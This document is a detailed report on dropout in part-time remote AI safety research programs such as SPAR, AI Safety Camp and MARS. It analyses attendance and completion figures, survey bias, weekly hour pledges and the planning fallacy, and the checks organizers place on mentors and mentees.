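# Dropout in part-time remote AI safety research programs and how organizers respond

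## How part-time remote research programs work and what counts as dropping out

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Mentored research programs are the most common way for outsiders to enter the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) estimates that selective full-time programs accept around 3–10% of applicants, and part-time remote programs closer to 20%.

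A part-time remote program puts newcomers, called mentees, into a small online team for about three months, usually without pay and alongside a job or a degree. A mentor proposes and guides the team's project. Some mentees and mentors stop taking part before the program ends.

### Three programs

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) began as an intercollegiate program organized by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, according to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. Kairos, an organization that helps newcomers into AI safety work, took over SPAR with the Spring 2025 round. SPAR offered 46 projects that spring and more than 80 in the fall, when it expected to accept over 200 mentees. It advertised more than 130 projects for spring 2026 and called that round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

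A SPAR round starts when mentors propose projects. SPAR's staff decide which to list, and mentees apply to the ones they like. From that point the mentor has nearly all the power. Mentors can write their own application questions and take as many mentees as they want, or none. In fall 2025, applications per project ranged from five to 249, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The spring 2026 research period ran from 16 February to 16 May. Each round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams show posters and give short talks to people from AI safety organizations. Teams can continue their projects afterwards.

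AI Safety Camp is built around a yearly calendar. By late 2023 its organizers had run eight editions with 74 teams and 251 participants. The camp calls its mentees "team members" and its mentors "project leads" (until recently "research leads"). These were the dates that AI Safety Camp set for the 2026 edition, with the later application deadline from its call for team members:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
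| Would-be leads submit project proposals | by 28 September 2025 |
| Leads revise proposals after organizers' comments | by 19 October |
| Organizers publish accepted projects and open team applications | 25 October |
| Team applications close | 23 November (originally 16 November) |
| Leads finish choosing their teams | 21 December |
| Opening weekend | 10–11 January 2026 |
| Teams do the research and meet weekly | 12 January to 19 April |
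| Final presentations | 24–27 April (preliminary) |

The next edition follows much the same timetable, with team applications open from 13 to 29 November 2026. Teams normally have three to five people, including the lead. The lead reads the applications, interviews applicants and makes the final selection. In the 2024 edition, each team also had a coordinator, a member who scheduled meetings and checked on people's progress with their tasks.

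Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, is a mostly remote program that starts in person. The hub's *MARS 2.0* describes how participants in early 2025 spent a week together in Cambridge, with accommodation and meals provided, and then worked remotely until April. For the summer 2026 round, the hub planned to hold the opening week in Oxford (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026), and its *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* had teams continuing remotely through September. When recruiting mentors for an earlier round, the hub described MARS as closest to SPAR in format and applicants, apart from the in-person week. It added that mentors and participants had mostly been positive about how the week gave projects momentum, but this was the organizer's impression, with no figures or comparison with teams that started online.

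### What makes leaving easy

Mentees in all three programs give up little or no income by leaving. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it announced the 2026 edition, MARS participants volunteered their time in 2025, and SPAR's project grants of up to $30,000 are for research expenses such as computing.

Participants may also have other commitments. AI Safety Camp advertises that people can take part alongside a degree or day job, and SPAR accepts anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. A project that runs from January or February into April or May will overlap with exams for many students. Circumstances can also change before the work starts, and someone who had time when they applied may have a new job by the first meeting. The 2026 camp's opening weekend came nearly seven weeks after team applications closed, and the gap at SPAR was almost five weeks. The winter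 round of MARS started on 1 December, with applications due by 1 October.

SPAR offers some in-person meetups and MARS opens with an in-person week, but most contact is through a weekly call and written messages. This makes it harder to notice that someone has stopped working than in an office, where colleagues would see an empty desk the same morning. If a team meets every Monday, a person who stops working on Tuesday can go unnoticed for six days, or longer if the others assume they missed the first call because of a busy week.

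Finally, a team depends heavily on one mentor, who thought of the project, chose the people and may be the only one who knows the research area well. SPAR expects mentors to supervise for 2–10 hours a week. Earlier editions of AI Safety Camp give only a hint of how badly a team suffers when its mentor is mostly absent. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside review, found that most mentors understandably did not put in many hours, which left project decisions to the participants. They still felt afterwards that they could contribute to the field, so a team can benefit from a project even if its mentor is rarely involved.

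The camp has since changed the role. In the discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors's *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Linda Linsefors, one of the two organizers, explained that a lead's main job is to plan and run a project, with general mentorship as an extra, and that the camp requires leads to take an active part in the work. Linsefors argued that this largely makes up for leads having less experience than mentors elsewhere. It also means that a team whose lead quits loses a working researcher as well as its guide. MARS teams depend a little less on one person because each has a research manager in addition to the mentor.

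### The ways of leaving

People use "dropout" for several quite different events, and these do different amounts of damage.

A no-show is someone who never attends a program after being accepted or confirming a place. The team loses a member it had planned on, and somebody else could have had the place. In fall 2025, SPAR accepted only 13% of those who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. But a no-show is about the easiest loss to repair, because the mentor has a list of other applicants and a replacement who arrives in the first week has missed almost nothing.

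Someone who announces an exit halfway through is harder to replace, since a newcomer would need weeks to catch up. But with notice, the team can ask for the code and notes, divide up the remaining tasks or cut the project down to something fewer people can finish. The effect of an exit depends largely on team size. SPAR has described projects receiving anywhere from 5 to 100 hours of work a week from everyone combined. A project at the bottom of that range may have only one mentee, whose exit ends it, while a team of five can usually continue.

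A participant who goes silent leaves the same work undone as one who quits openly, and also delays the team, because nobody knows whether to wait. Suppose a member of an AI Safety Camp team stops answering and the others hold that person's tasks open for three weeks. They have then lost about a fifth of the 14-week research period on that part of the project. Somebody also has to send messages asking what happened, which is unpleasant work for a volunteer. It is far better for the team if someone who is quitting says so in week four than if the others are still hoping in week seven that the person will return.

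Some participants come to the calls but do no work between them. They may be the hardest to deal with, since they haven't left and nobody can give their place away. Their tasks go undone while the team plans as if the work were progressing, and attendance records don't reveal the problem. They can also cause trouble over credit. SPAR tells applicants that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, and a team with an idle member has to decide whether to list that person.

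A mentor who withdraws during a project can end it for everyone. The mentees may have the skills to continue, but they no longer have someone to tell them whether a result is interesting or a dead end, and no other mentor has agreed to take them on. AI Safety Camp tries to guard against this by assessing whether prospective leads have the skills, commitment and time to follow through, because it will help them recruit people who will rely on them. A mentor can also withdraw gradually, skipping calls and answering late, and it is hard for mentees to complain about someone whose recommendation they may want.

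Withdrawing before a program starts is often legitimate. SPAR told prospective mentors for Spring 2025 that a proposal committed them to nothing until they accepted mentees, and the Cambridge organizers encouraged mentors to feel comfortable withdrawing if they found no great collaborators. If a mentor cancels a project at this stage, no team has formed yet, but applicants lose the hours they spent on their applications, and perhaps a chance elsewhere if they applied to nothing else. Cancelling after accepting mentees but before the first meeting is worse, because other projects may have filled their places by then.

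### Whom a dropout figure counts

Attrition, or dropout, is the share of people starting a program who stop before it ends. It excludes no-shows, who never started. The completion rate is the share of a given group who met the program's stated finishing requirement, and it can be interpreted only if the group is known.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A program accepts 100 mentees. Ten never attend, 15 stop partway, and five come to every call but never hand in the required report. Attrition is 15 out of the 90 who started, or about 17%. If the organizers count the no-shows as dropouts, they will report 25 out of 100, or 25%. The completion rate is 70% of those accepted, or 78% of those who started. Any of these figures would be accurate, but if two programs with these same results reported attrition of 17% and 25%, a reader would wrongly conclude that one had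 retained more of its mentees.

Mentors complicate the count further. If a mentor with four mentees quits and the project collapses, a program might record one departure, four, or five, although only the mentor chose to leave. A dropout figure for mentees alone could therefore lead readers to blame mentees for a mentor's decision. A program that counts by project would record one failure.

Programs also differ in what counts as finishing. SPAR has required a midterm and a final report but treated the poster session as optional, so a mentee could skip the closing event and still complete the program. Each SPAR mentor also sets the requirements for participation, so standards could vary widely in a round of more than 130 projects. If a team submits one joint report, a member who stopped in the second month may still be listed on it. It would also be a mistake to count people as dropouts because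 they stopped on the official last day while their teammates went on to finish a paper. AI Safety Camp advises teams not to commit at the start to anything beyond the official end.

Published participant counts for the same program can differ, which changes the dropout rate. In January 2024, soon after the ninth AI Safety Camp began, Remmelt and Linsefors counted 130 participants in 26 projects. After the camp ended, AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gave the number as 159. Dropout cannot explain an increase. The larger count may include one lead for each of the 29 projects that had opened for applications, since 130 plus 29 is 159, but the match could be a coincidence. If 30 people had stopped early, attrition would be 23% on the smaller count and 19% on the larger.

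SPAR's project counts also don't show how many projects were abandoned. SPAR offered 46 projects for Spring 2025, and SPAR (2025) announced a Demo Day with "40+". The gap could be as large as six projects, but some mentors may never have taken on a team, and some teams may have done the research and skipped the event. There may also be no gap, since "40+" could mean 46.

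## What attendance and completion records show

SPAR and Kairos do not appear to have published a dropout rate for any round. AI Safety Camp hasn't stated one either, but its statistics suggest that roughly 11% of team members dropped out of one edition. Fuller records exist only for part-time online courses, in which people read about AI safety and discuss it in groups for a few hours a week. A much larger share of participants dropped out of those courses, but that is weak evidence of how many mentees quit a research team.

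### SPAR and AI Safety Camp

SPAR's organizers may never have counted how many mentees dropped out. In spring 2023, when a student group at UC Berkeley ran the program, mentors took on 38 mentees, 17 from Berkeley and 21 from elsewhere. The organizers wrote afterwards that they had spent little time overseeing projects mid-semester, which made it harder to notice the ones going off track. They listed several of their own failures, such as starting preparations only a month ahead, but did not mention mentees quitting. Some mentees may still have quit, but nobody has grounds for calling dropout at SPAR a measured problem.

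AI Safety Camp publishes statistics for each edition. For the ninth, which ran from January to April 2024, it lists 156 people accepted, 122 team members "joining camp" and 108 "leaving camp". "Leaving" must mean being there at the end rather than quitting, because the organizers say about 402 people have "left camp" over the years, and the 108 plus everyone who joined the first eight editions, including the eighth edition's leads and outside collaborators, comes to exactly 402. The ninth edition's net loss was therefore 14 of 122 team members, or 11%.

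The number of departures could be higher. Four late applicants joined projects, and if the 108 includes them but the 122 does not, 18 people left (15%). The organizers also stopped distinguishing outside collaborators from team members that year, which could hide more departures.

It's also unclear how many of the 14 chose to leave. AI Safety Camp lists five of the 29 projects as cancelled but doesn't make clear at what stage. Teams averaged about four members besides the lead, so the cancelled projects alone could account for the whole loss. In that case, the figure would mostly reflect leads and projects failing rather than mentees losing interest.

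No other online edition has a usable count of who remained. The entry for the tenth edition also shows 108 "leaving", but the organizers had copied that number from the ninth as a placeholder. For earlier editions, there are only scattered remarks that one participant dropped out early in 2020 and a one-person team stopped in 2022. In the discussion under AI Safety Camp's call for team members for 2025, an organizer wrote that people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped one, but gave no number. A count of people would miss these exits because someone who drops one of two teams is still in the camp.

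The statistics are better on losses before the start. These are the figures for the online editions that lasted several months:

| Edition | Accepted | Joined | Lost before the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2021) | 23 | 22 | 4% |
| 6 (2022) | 49 | 45 | 8% |
| 8 (2023) | 81 | 65 | 20% |
| 9 (2024) | 156 | 122 | 22% |
| 10 (2025) | 173 (invited) | 156 | 10% |

In the ninth edition, 34 accepted people did not start the camp, more than twice the net loss during the camp itself. Some probably didn't show up and others probably declined, perhaps for another program, but the camp doesn't separate the two. The loss before the start fell to 10% in 2025, which may not be a real improvement, because the organizers also changed the label from "accepted" to "invited" and may have changed what they counted.

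### Part-time online courses

AIS Collab Germany runs weekly discussion groups for people new to AI safety, with two to three hours of work a week and an optional project. Its published attendance record, which covers two rounds, is the most complete of any program in this report.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Accepted | over 95% confirmed | 82 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
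| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completion, including no-shows | 25% of applicants | 46% of those accepted |
| Completion among attendees | 48% | 63% |
| Attendance at the start | about 90% | about 78% |
| Attendance later | about 40% by week 8 | about 38% in weeks 6–7, then 48% at the end |
| Projects submitted | fewer than 5 | 2 |

Most of the winter losses were the 55 applicants who never attended; another 33 people started but did not complete. In summer, 22 applicants never attended and 22 people started but did not complete. Almost everyone who applied got in, so applying was not a strong sign that someone intended to take part.

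The weekly percentages must be shares of the people who attended at least once, because only 63 people ever attended the winter round, and 90% of its 118 applicants would be 106. This means about 25 people attended week 8 of the winter round, but 30 completed the course. In the summer round, about 29 attended the last session and 38 completed the course. Some people therefore completed the course without attending its last session, and AIS Collab Germany does not define what a "successful" completion required.

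Attendance also rose again at the end of the summer round. Some of the people missing in weeks six and seven had presumably been on holiday or busy, and an organizer who counted everyone missing in week seven as a dropout would have been wrong about several of them.

Completion among attendees was 15 or 16 points higher in summer than in winter, possibly for reasons unrelated to anything the organizers did. With about 60 people in each round, chance could produce a gap of that size. The mix of people also changed, with the alignment track accounting for half of the completions in winter and 32 of 38 in summer.

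Projects are the part of the course most like the work in SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and very few participants submitted one. Projects were optional, so skipping one doesn't count as dropping out. But most people who kept attending discussions didn't produce a project either, so discussion attendance should be used cautiously to predict who will do research.

It's hard to tell whether research programs should lose more people than courses do. Research takes more hours, which should lead more people to drop out. But mentees may also have more reason to stay, because they have usually competed for their place, have teammates waiting for results and may get a paper out of it. Someone who misses a course discussion has little effect on the rest of the group.

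In spring 2025 the course became much larger and more international. AIS Collab Germany reports 372 applicants, 312 accepted and 236 "active participants", with completion left blank until the round ended. The share of accepted people who became active isn't comparable with the 2024 share, though the organizers noted an improvement from 73% to 76%. In 2024 "active" meant attending at least one session, and in 2025 it meant being assigned to a group. Some of the 236 may never have attended, and if as few as ten didn't, the share under the 2024 definition would be lower than in 2024.

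An older online seminar on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) did better. EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, ran it in summer 2021. It accepted 168 of roughly 260 applicants and put them in groups of about five, which met weekly for seven weeks. Around 120 participants, or 71% of those accepted, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, missing no more than one or two. The closest comparison is the 46% in Germany in summer 2024, which also counts everyone accepted, although completing the German course may have required something different.

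EA Cambridge was more selective, and its staff spent much of their time finding another group for people who had missed a session. The organizers thought lockdowns might partly explain the large number of applications, and people stuck at home may also have found it easier to keep attending. One round is not enough to separate these explanations. The seminar's attendance figure also covers only the discussions, and EA Cambridge reported no completion rate for the optional four-week project that followed.

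BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs some of the largest AI safety courses, has published little about completion for its size. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 93% of confirmed participants reached their first session. That is far above the 53% of winter applicants who ever attended in Germany, but BlueDot counted participants as confirmed only after they submitted their availability, so the count could exclude people who had already lost interest.

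Jones also said attendance fell as the course moved from discussions to projects, but didn't give the size of the fall or a completion rate. A rate based on certificates would have been little use for measuring project completion, since participants could earn a certificate by attending almost every discussion without submitting anything. No completion rate for a 2025 or 2026 BlueDot course appears to be public.

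Part-time programs can have high completion rates. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that 19 of 21 participants finished TARA, an Australian program with in-person sessions and a refundable deposit.

### The program with 298 sign-ups

The most dramatic drop was in the Moonshot Alignment Program, which invited people to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Its organizer reported in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* that 298 people signed up, about half of them with PhDs, and about 15 took part.

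The organizer blamed a disorganized start that came two weeks late, and convincingly explained how that happened. The program had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, but only the organizer turned out to be able to write it. A teammate's custom software for reviewing applications then took days to fix, when reviewing them by hand would have been quicker. The research guides for participants also needed far more reading and mathematics than expected.

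Two weeks is a long delay for a five-week program, and applicants who had cleared their calendars may well have had other plans by the time it began. But the 95% drop from 298 applicants to 15 attendees is not an attrition rate, because the organizer had meant to select among the applicants, and the post does not give the number accepted. The organizer also did not report asking absentees why they stayed away, and a free online program with an ambitious title will attract some people who apply and then forget about it. Starting on time would probably have raised attendance, but nobody knows by how much.

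### Who fills in the feedback form

Programs usually ask participants for their opinions at the end, when many of the dissatisfied have left. At the sixth AI Safety Camp, 42 of the 45 people who joined answered a question on the pre-camp form, but only 19 filled in the post-camp form. At the ninth, 122 team members joined and the organizers received 44 forms. The number of missing forms is not a count of dropouts, because many people who finish also ignore surveys. But participants who stopped answering their team's messages partway through are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire months later.

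The German course, AIS Collab Germany, is an extreme case of low survey response. It received about 18 responses from 63 attendees in winter and about eight from 60 in summer, and warned that the results were indicative at best. The summer respondents rated the sense of community at about 9.1 out of 10. The organizers also reported that around a quarter of participants planned to look into careers in AI safety, which among eight respondents is about two people.

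The bias can be large even if every finisher replies. Suppose the 38 people who completed the summer round would rate its sessions 4 out of 5, and the 22 who attended but didn't complete it would rate them 2.5. A survey of finishers would give an average of 4, while the average across all attendees would be about 3.5. The finishers' average would stay at 4 however many unhappy people left before the survey, so good ratings from finishers don't rule out a serious retention problem.

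EA Cambridge had a much better response rate, with 83 forms from 168 participants. Most respondents considered the seminar two to ten times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. The organizers acknowledged that these answers might not represent the whole group. Those who did not reply probably include most of the participants who stopped attending.

### When leaving is a good result

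Leaving may not be a loss if the program exists to help people find out whether they like the work. AI Safety Camp has told funders that participants can test their fit for a career in AI safety, and it repeated the point when raising money for the 2026 edition. In the discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal for funds, a participant in the 2021–22 edition argued that the camp's low commitment is good for people who are still finding out.

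The argument has force, because a test of fit is a poor one if nobody fails it. If a software engineer discovers after four weeks of evenings that research is miserable, the program has helped that person find out before taking a bigger step, such as quitting a job or starting a PhD. Pressing the engineer to stay for another ten weeks would add little information. A program could also eliminate attrition by admitting only people who are already certain, but those are the people who need the program least.

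Dropping out is a successful test of fit only when people leave because of what they learned about the work. A student who quits because of exams hasn't learned whether research suits them. Someone with an absent mentor may conclude that research is a bad fit when only the project was, and the field could lose a good researcher. A commenter on SPAR's account of its 2023 round similarly warned that a newcomer's bad results are weak evidence of low potential. The team also loses a member, whatever the reason. If organizers count every exit as a successful test without knowing why people left, dropout can never count as evidence against the program.

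The best evidence that participants use these programs to test their fit for the field comes from Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher who interviewed a sample of AI Safety Camp participants and mentors. Before the interviews, Steiner attributed 35% of the camp's value to signalling that helps people break into the field, 25% to the research itself and 15% to learning. Afterward, Steiner revised the estimate to 35% for testing fit, 30% for signalling and 15% for the research. These percentages are Steiner's impressions, not calculated figures. Some participants had decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner regarded as a kind of success.

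Deciding against research is different from dropping out, though. A person can finish the camp and present the project before deciding, so the team still gets their work. Steiner did not report how many interviewees had left early, if any, or how many of those who decided against research had finished their projects first. The interviews support the idea that a camp can teach people what they don't want to do, but they don't show whether the people who left in week five had learned this.

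The camp's organizers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp's impact. Arb surveyed participants from all editions and received 24 replies, about 10% of participants. Because surveys tend to attract people with strong opinions, it also researched the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps independently of the survey. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting their camp projects. Arb then excluded people who already had relevant research experience, which left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

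In the survey, four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, while the career search suggested a rate of 8%. If every participant who did not answer the survey had gained nothing, the rate would be four of 249, or 1.6%. Arb trusted the 8% figure most, and looking people up is a better way to learn about those who have stopped answering email.

Even the career search can't show what happened to dropouts, because Arb Research did not separate people who finished from people who left. Dropouts could be among the 21 people whose first publication came after the camp, the other 80, or both. The 101 may also include people who never started, because Arb counted 32 participants in the fourth camp, the number AI Safety Camp accepted, although only 24 joined.

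A missing publication is also ambiguous. The participant may have tried research, disliked it and be happily doing something else, or may have wanted to continue but couldn't find funding. Arb suggested further work on why some participants never moved into AI safety, and whether they had lacked interest or money.

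## What programs ask about hours and commitment before they start

Lack of time is one reason for leaving that organizers can ask about in advance. SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS all tell applicants roughly how many hours a week to expect, and each has some way of checking whether people can manage it. These rules are good evidence of what organizers worry about, but it is unclear whether they reduce dropout, because no organizer appears to have compared dropout with and without them.

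### How many hours programs ask for

| Program | Round | Mentees, hours a week | Mentors, hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | 5–40, typically 5–20 | 2–10 |
| AI Safety Camp | 2026 | 10 | at least 10 |
| MARS | Summer 2025 | 8–15 or more | about 10 in the opening week, then weekly check-ins |

SPAR has widened the range of weekly hours it lists for projects. It quoted an average of 5 to 15 hours in 2024 and was advertising 5 to 20 by late 2025. In January 2026 it put the top of the range at 40, which is a full-time job, but its announcement of the same round said projects typically require 5 to 20 hours, so the 40-hour ones are presumably rare. For mentors, SPAR listed 2 to 10 hours for spring 2026, whereas for fall 2025 it had expected up to 15 from those who wanted more mentees or closer supervision.

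AI Safety Camp raised its minimum weekly hours. For the 2024 edition, it expected at least 5 hours a week from every team member, including time in meetings, and let leads favor applicants who could give more. A year later the minimum was 10 hours. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the page for the 2026 camp, lists the same 10-hour minimum for everyone on a project.

MARS participants were expected to give about 8 hours a week in early 2025. For that summer's round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised 8–15 hours or more, but its *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* only required applicants to confirm that they understood the commitment was about 8 hours. Someone who agreed to 8 hours and joined a 15-hour project would have to work almost twice as many hours as they had agreed to. AIS Collab Germany, the discussion course, has also called for clearer time expectations.

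### How much research a pledge buys

Meetings and messages take up time whether a mentee works 5 hours a week or 20, so small pledges leave less time for research than they seem to. In this invented example, two mentees work on a project for 14 weeks, the length of the 2026 camp's research period, and each spends two hours a week on meetings and messages.

| Weekly pledge | Total hours | Meetings and messages | Left for research |
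|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| 20 hours | 280 | 28 | 252 |

Quadrupling the pledged hours gives six times as much research time. The ratio depends on how much the team talks (it would be 4.75 with one hour a week of meetings and messages), but research time always grows by a larger factor than the pledge. On the same assumptions, AI Safety Camp's move from 5 hours to 10 raised each member's research time from 42 hours to 112, or about 2.7 times.

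Losing an hour also matters more when a mentee has pledged only a few. If the 5-hour mentee finds only four hours one week, they lose a third of that week's research time, while the 20-hour mentee would barely notice a lost hour. In a week with just two free hours, the 5-hour mentee can attend the call and answer messages but do no research, which looks the same to the rest of the team as losing interest.

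### Why people promise too much

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. Four students still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the 37 met their prediction.

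The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible. The average answer was 48.6 days, a week short of the actual average, although a gap that small could be chance in a group this size. Fewer than half the students finished by their worst-case date.

The thesis was an unusual task, so the second study covered ordinary ones. In it, 104 students named work they meant to finish in the coming week. They predicted that their academic projects would take 5.8 days on average, but the projects took 10.7. They had been 74% sure of meeting these predictions and met 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. This is a problem for programs that rely on applicants' promises, because it suggests that people can overpromise in good faith, even when they expect someone to check.

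A third study offers a likely explanation. Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about how earlier projects had gone.

Later research has found the same bias in many other settings. *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning backward from the goal makes predictions more realistic, cites studies of personal, academic and work-related tasks. In a doctoral thesis, Friesdorf (2019) listed taking on too many projects as one consequence of the bias.

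These experiments measured when people finished, not how many hours they could spare each week, so they don't show how far a mentee will fall short of a pledge of 10 hours a week. But finishing other work late can cut into those hours fairly directly. Suppose a student applies to a research program in November, expecting to submit a thesis just before the program starts. If the thesis runs three weeks late, as the average one did in the first study, the student will miss most of the first three weeks of research, when the team is deciding who does what.

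In the thesis study, students who predicted later dates generally did finish later (the correlation was 0.77). A mentor can therefore learn something by comparing two applicants' pledges, even if both are too high. But applicants, unlike the students, are competing for places and so have a reason to exaggerate.

### How to budget for a program

Applicants should first account for commitments they can't move, such as jobs, classes and family, and then for exams and travel during the program. They can pledge only the hours left in an ordinary week, which should be a typical week from the last month or two because nearly everyone expects the next few months to be quieter.

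Suppose a student has 12 free hours in an ordinary week, but none during two weeks of exams and one week of travel. Over 14 weeks, the student can give 132 hours, or about 9.4 a week, which is below AI Safety Camp's minimum. Pledging 12 hours a week would overstate the total by 36 hours, even if nothing unexpected happened. The student would do better to tell the mentor, "I can usually do 10 hours, but nothing in weeks nine to eleven." The team can plan around that, and the two unpledged hours in an ordinary week leave some room for a bad one.

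The psychology research supports checking the pledge against past experience. In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues eliminated the optimistic bias by telling people to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. An applicant can do this by working out how many hours they actually spent on their last side project. Mentors could easily ask for that figure on the application before asking for a pledge. Another person's opinion may also help, but observers in the fifth study overestimated how long others would take, so a friend's guess may be too pessimistic.

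### Checks on mentors

AI Safety Camp checks leads more thoroughly than team members, which makes sense given how much a team loses when its lead quits. The camp judges a lead's skills, commitment and time, and in its proposal template it asks leads how many hours a week they commit to on average and what they will do if the plan fails. Leads may delegate a job such as scheduling meetings, but must be ready to take it back if the other person doesn't do it. The camp posts the final plans on its website, so applicants can read what a lead has promised before they apply.

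Organizers learn more from the revision period. AI Safety Camp promises at least one call with an organizer to everyone who submits a proposal on time, and it judges the revised version. The camp offers this as help with the project, but it is also a small test of whether the lead has time, since a person who can't find time to answer comments in October will probably struggle to run a team in February.

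AI Safety Camp lets each lead run only one project. It introduced this limit for 2025, after allowing two and recommending one for 2024. The change followed the edition with five cancelled projects, although the camp hasn't said the cancellations were the reason.

SPAR gives mentors more freedom. It has let them run as many projects as they can supervise as promised, though it advises against taking on more mentees than they can properly support. Kairos counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in fall 2025, or about four per project. If a mentor with four mentees commits two hours a week, the bottom of SPAR's range, a weekly one-hour team meeting and a half-hour meeting with each mentee every other week would use all of that time, leaving none to read anyone's work.

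SPAR sensibly lets mentors cancel freely until they accept mentees. Mentors don't know who will apply when they write a proposal, and those who feel obliged to take a poor match may be more likely to disengage partway through. SPAR's policy is weaker after acceptance. It has told mentors to let their teams know about problems as soon as possible, but its published guidance sets no penalty for quitting. MARS gave mentors a small financial reason to stay in summer 2025, when it paid them $30 an hour.

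### Checks on mentees

AI Safety Camp allows team members to join only one team. In the discussion under the 2025 call for applicants, an organizer explained that joining a team means promising it at least 10 hours a week. Members can still help other teams informally.

SPAR had no such limit when it wrote its earlier guide for mentees. Instead, an organizer would contact anyone who had accepted several projects totaling more than 30 hours a week, to make sure they could sustain it. This check would catch the most extreme cases, such as a student who accepts two 20-hour projects, but 30 hours is a high threshold for a part-time program. Someone with a full-time job could accept two 14-hour projects and work about 68 hours a week without hearing from an organizer. SPAR would do better to ask mentees how many hours they have free and compare that with the total they have accepted.

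MARS relies more on its application process. Applicants confirm the weekly hours, state whether they can attend the in-person week, and may then face a coding test or written assignment, followed by tasks from individual mentors. The tests are meant to measure ability, but the effort they take probably also discourages people with only a passing interest. Other programs vary in how closely they screen applicants. A Finnish bootcamp interviews them, while TARA selects without interviews.

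Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* also lists two to four weeks of preparatory work before the in-person week of the summer 2026 round of MARS. If somebody notices who hasn't done this work, they could spot a lack of time while the team can still adjust.

### Applying to many projects

SPAR encourages people to apply widely, and its fall 2025 acceptance rates seem to support the advice. SPAR reported these shares of applicants who got into at least one project:

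| Projects applied to | Accepted |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

People who sent more applications may also have been stronger or keener candidates, so the extra applications may not explain the whole difference. But each mentor decides separately, so each additional application does give a candidate another chance of being accepted.

Applicants risk overcommitting when several mentors say yes. SPAR has warned applicants that they may have to interview or accept on short notice, which leaves little time to work out how many hours they have. An applicant who has just received two offers after weeks of waiting will be tempted to take both. Applicants can avoid this, even if they apply to eight projects, by deciding on a total number of hours first and turning down whatever doesn't fit. A quick refusal also lets the mentor offer the place to someone else before the project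 begins.

### Should the minimum be high or low?

A high minimum number of weekly hours gets more research out of each mentee and leaves fewer team members who can attend meetings but do little else. CHIRP, a part-time research program in Cambridge whose topics include AI safety, requires at least 5 hours a week but says its most successful teams tend to include people who can give up to 10. This is weak evidence for a higher minimum, because keen people may both work longer and do better research, and because CHIRP's remark is about how successful teams were rather than whether people finished the program.

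A low minimum lets people with jobs or families take part. SPAR has said that its smaller time commitment sets it apart from other research programs because people can build skills in their spare time. A parent with a full-time job might have about seven free hours a week, which is enough for many SPAR projects but not for AI Safety Camp. A strict minimum also depends on honesty, because an applicant who would be rejected for admitting to seven free hours could get in by claiming 10.

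It is probably better for a program to set a low minimum and give a clear figure for each project. A demanding project can then require 15 hours, while a smaller one can be open to a parent who has only 7. SPAR works roughly this way, as did AI Safety Camp in 2024. This only helps if mentors state the real figure, since a project advertised at 5 hours that needs 12 will lose people whatever the program's rules are.

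The effect of AI Safety Camp's switch from a 5-hour minimum to 10 hours is unclear. The camp still grew, and the share of people lost before the start fell by more than half, as one would expect if the new rule discouraged people who were short of time. But the camp may also have counted accepted people differently that year, and it has no usable figure for how many stayed to the end.

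## What organizers do during a program and how well it has been tested

During a program, organizers try to keep people from dropping out with regular reports, private conversations, lighter workloads and sometimes money. A Finnish bootcamp that combined several of these measures lost one participant, and TARA, the Australian program with a deposit, lost two. Neither had a comparison group, so nobody knows which measures helped or whether the participants would have stayed anyway. In controlled experiments on online courses, one software tool raised completion considerably, but prompts to make a study plan mostly failed.

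### Reports and standups

SPAR's organizers recruited 12 mentors for their first round in spring 2023 and largely left them to run their own projects. This saved the organizers time, which they badly needed because one person did most of the work and there were about a dozen projects, while one organizer had expected three to five. But it also made failing projects harder to notice, and the organizers said they wanted to stay better informed in future rounds. They contrasted their approach with a program in Oxford whose organizers were more involved in assigning tasks.

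SPAR now expects much more contact. It asks mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee every week or two, stay reachable on a chat platform, and track who is doing which task. In *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship*, SPAR described the spring 2025 round's midterm and final reports as a way to give everyone something to show for the project. A year later, it told mentors that requiring regular written reports ensures steady progress. SPAR has published no evidence that the reports have this effect, and a mentee can write a respectable report about very little work.

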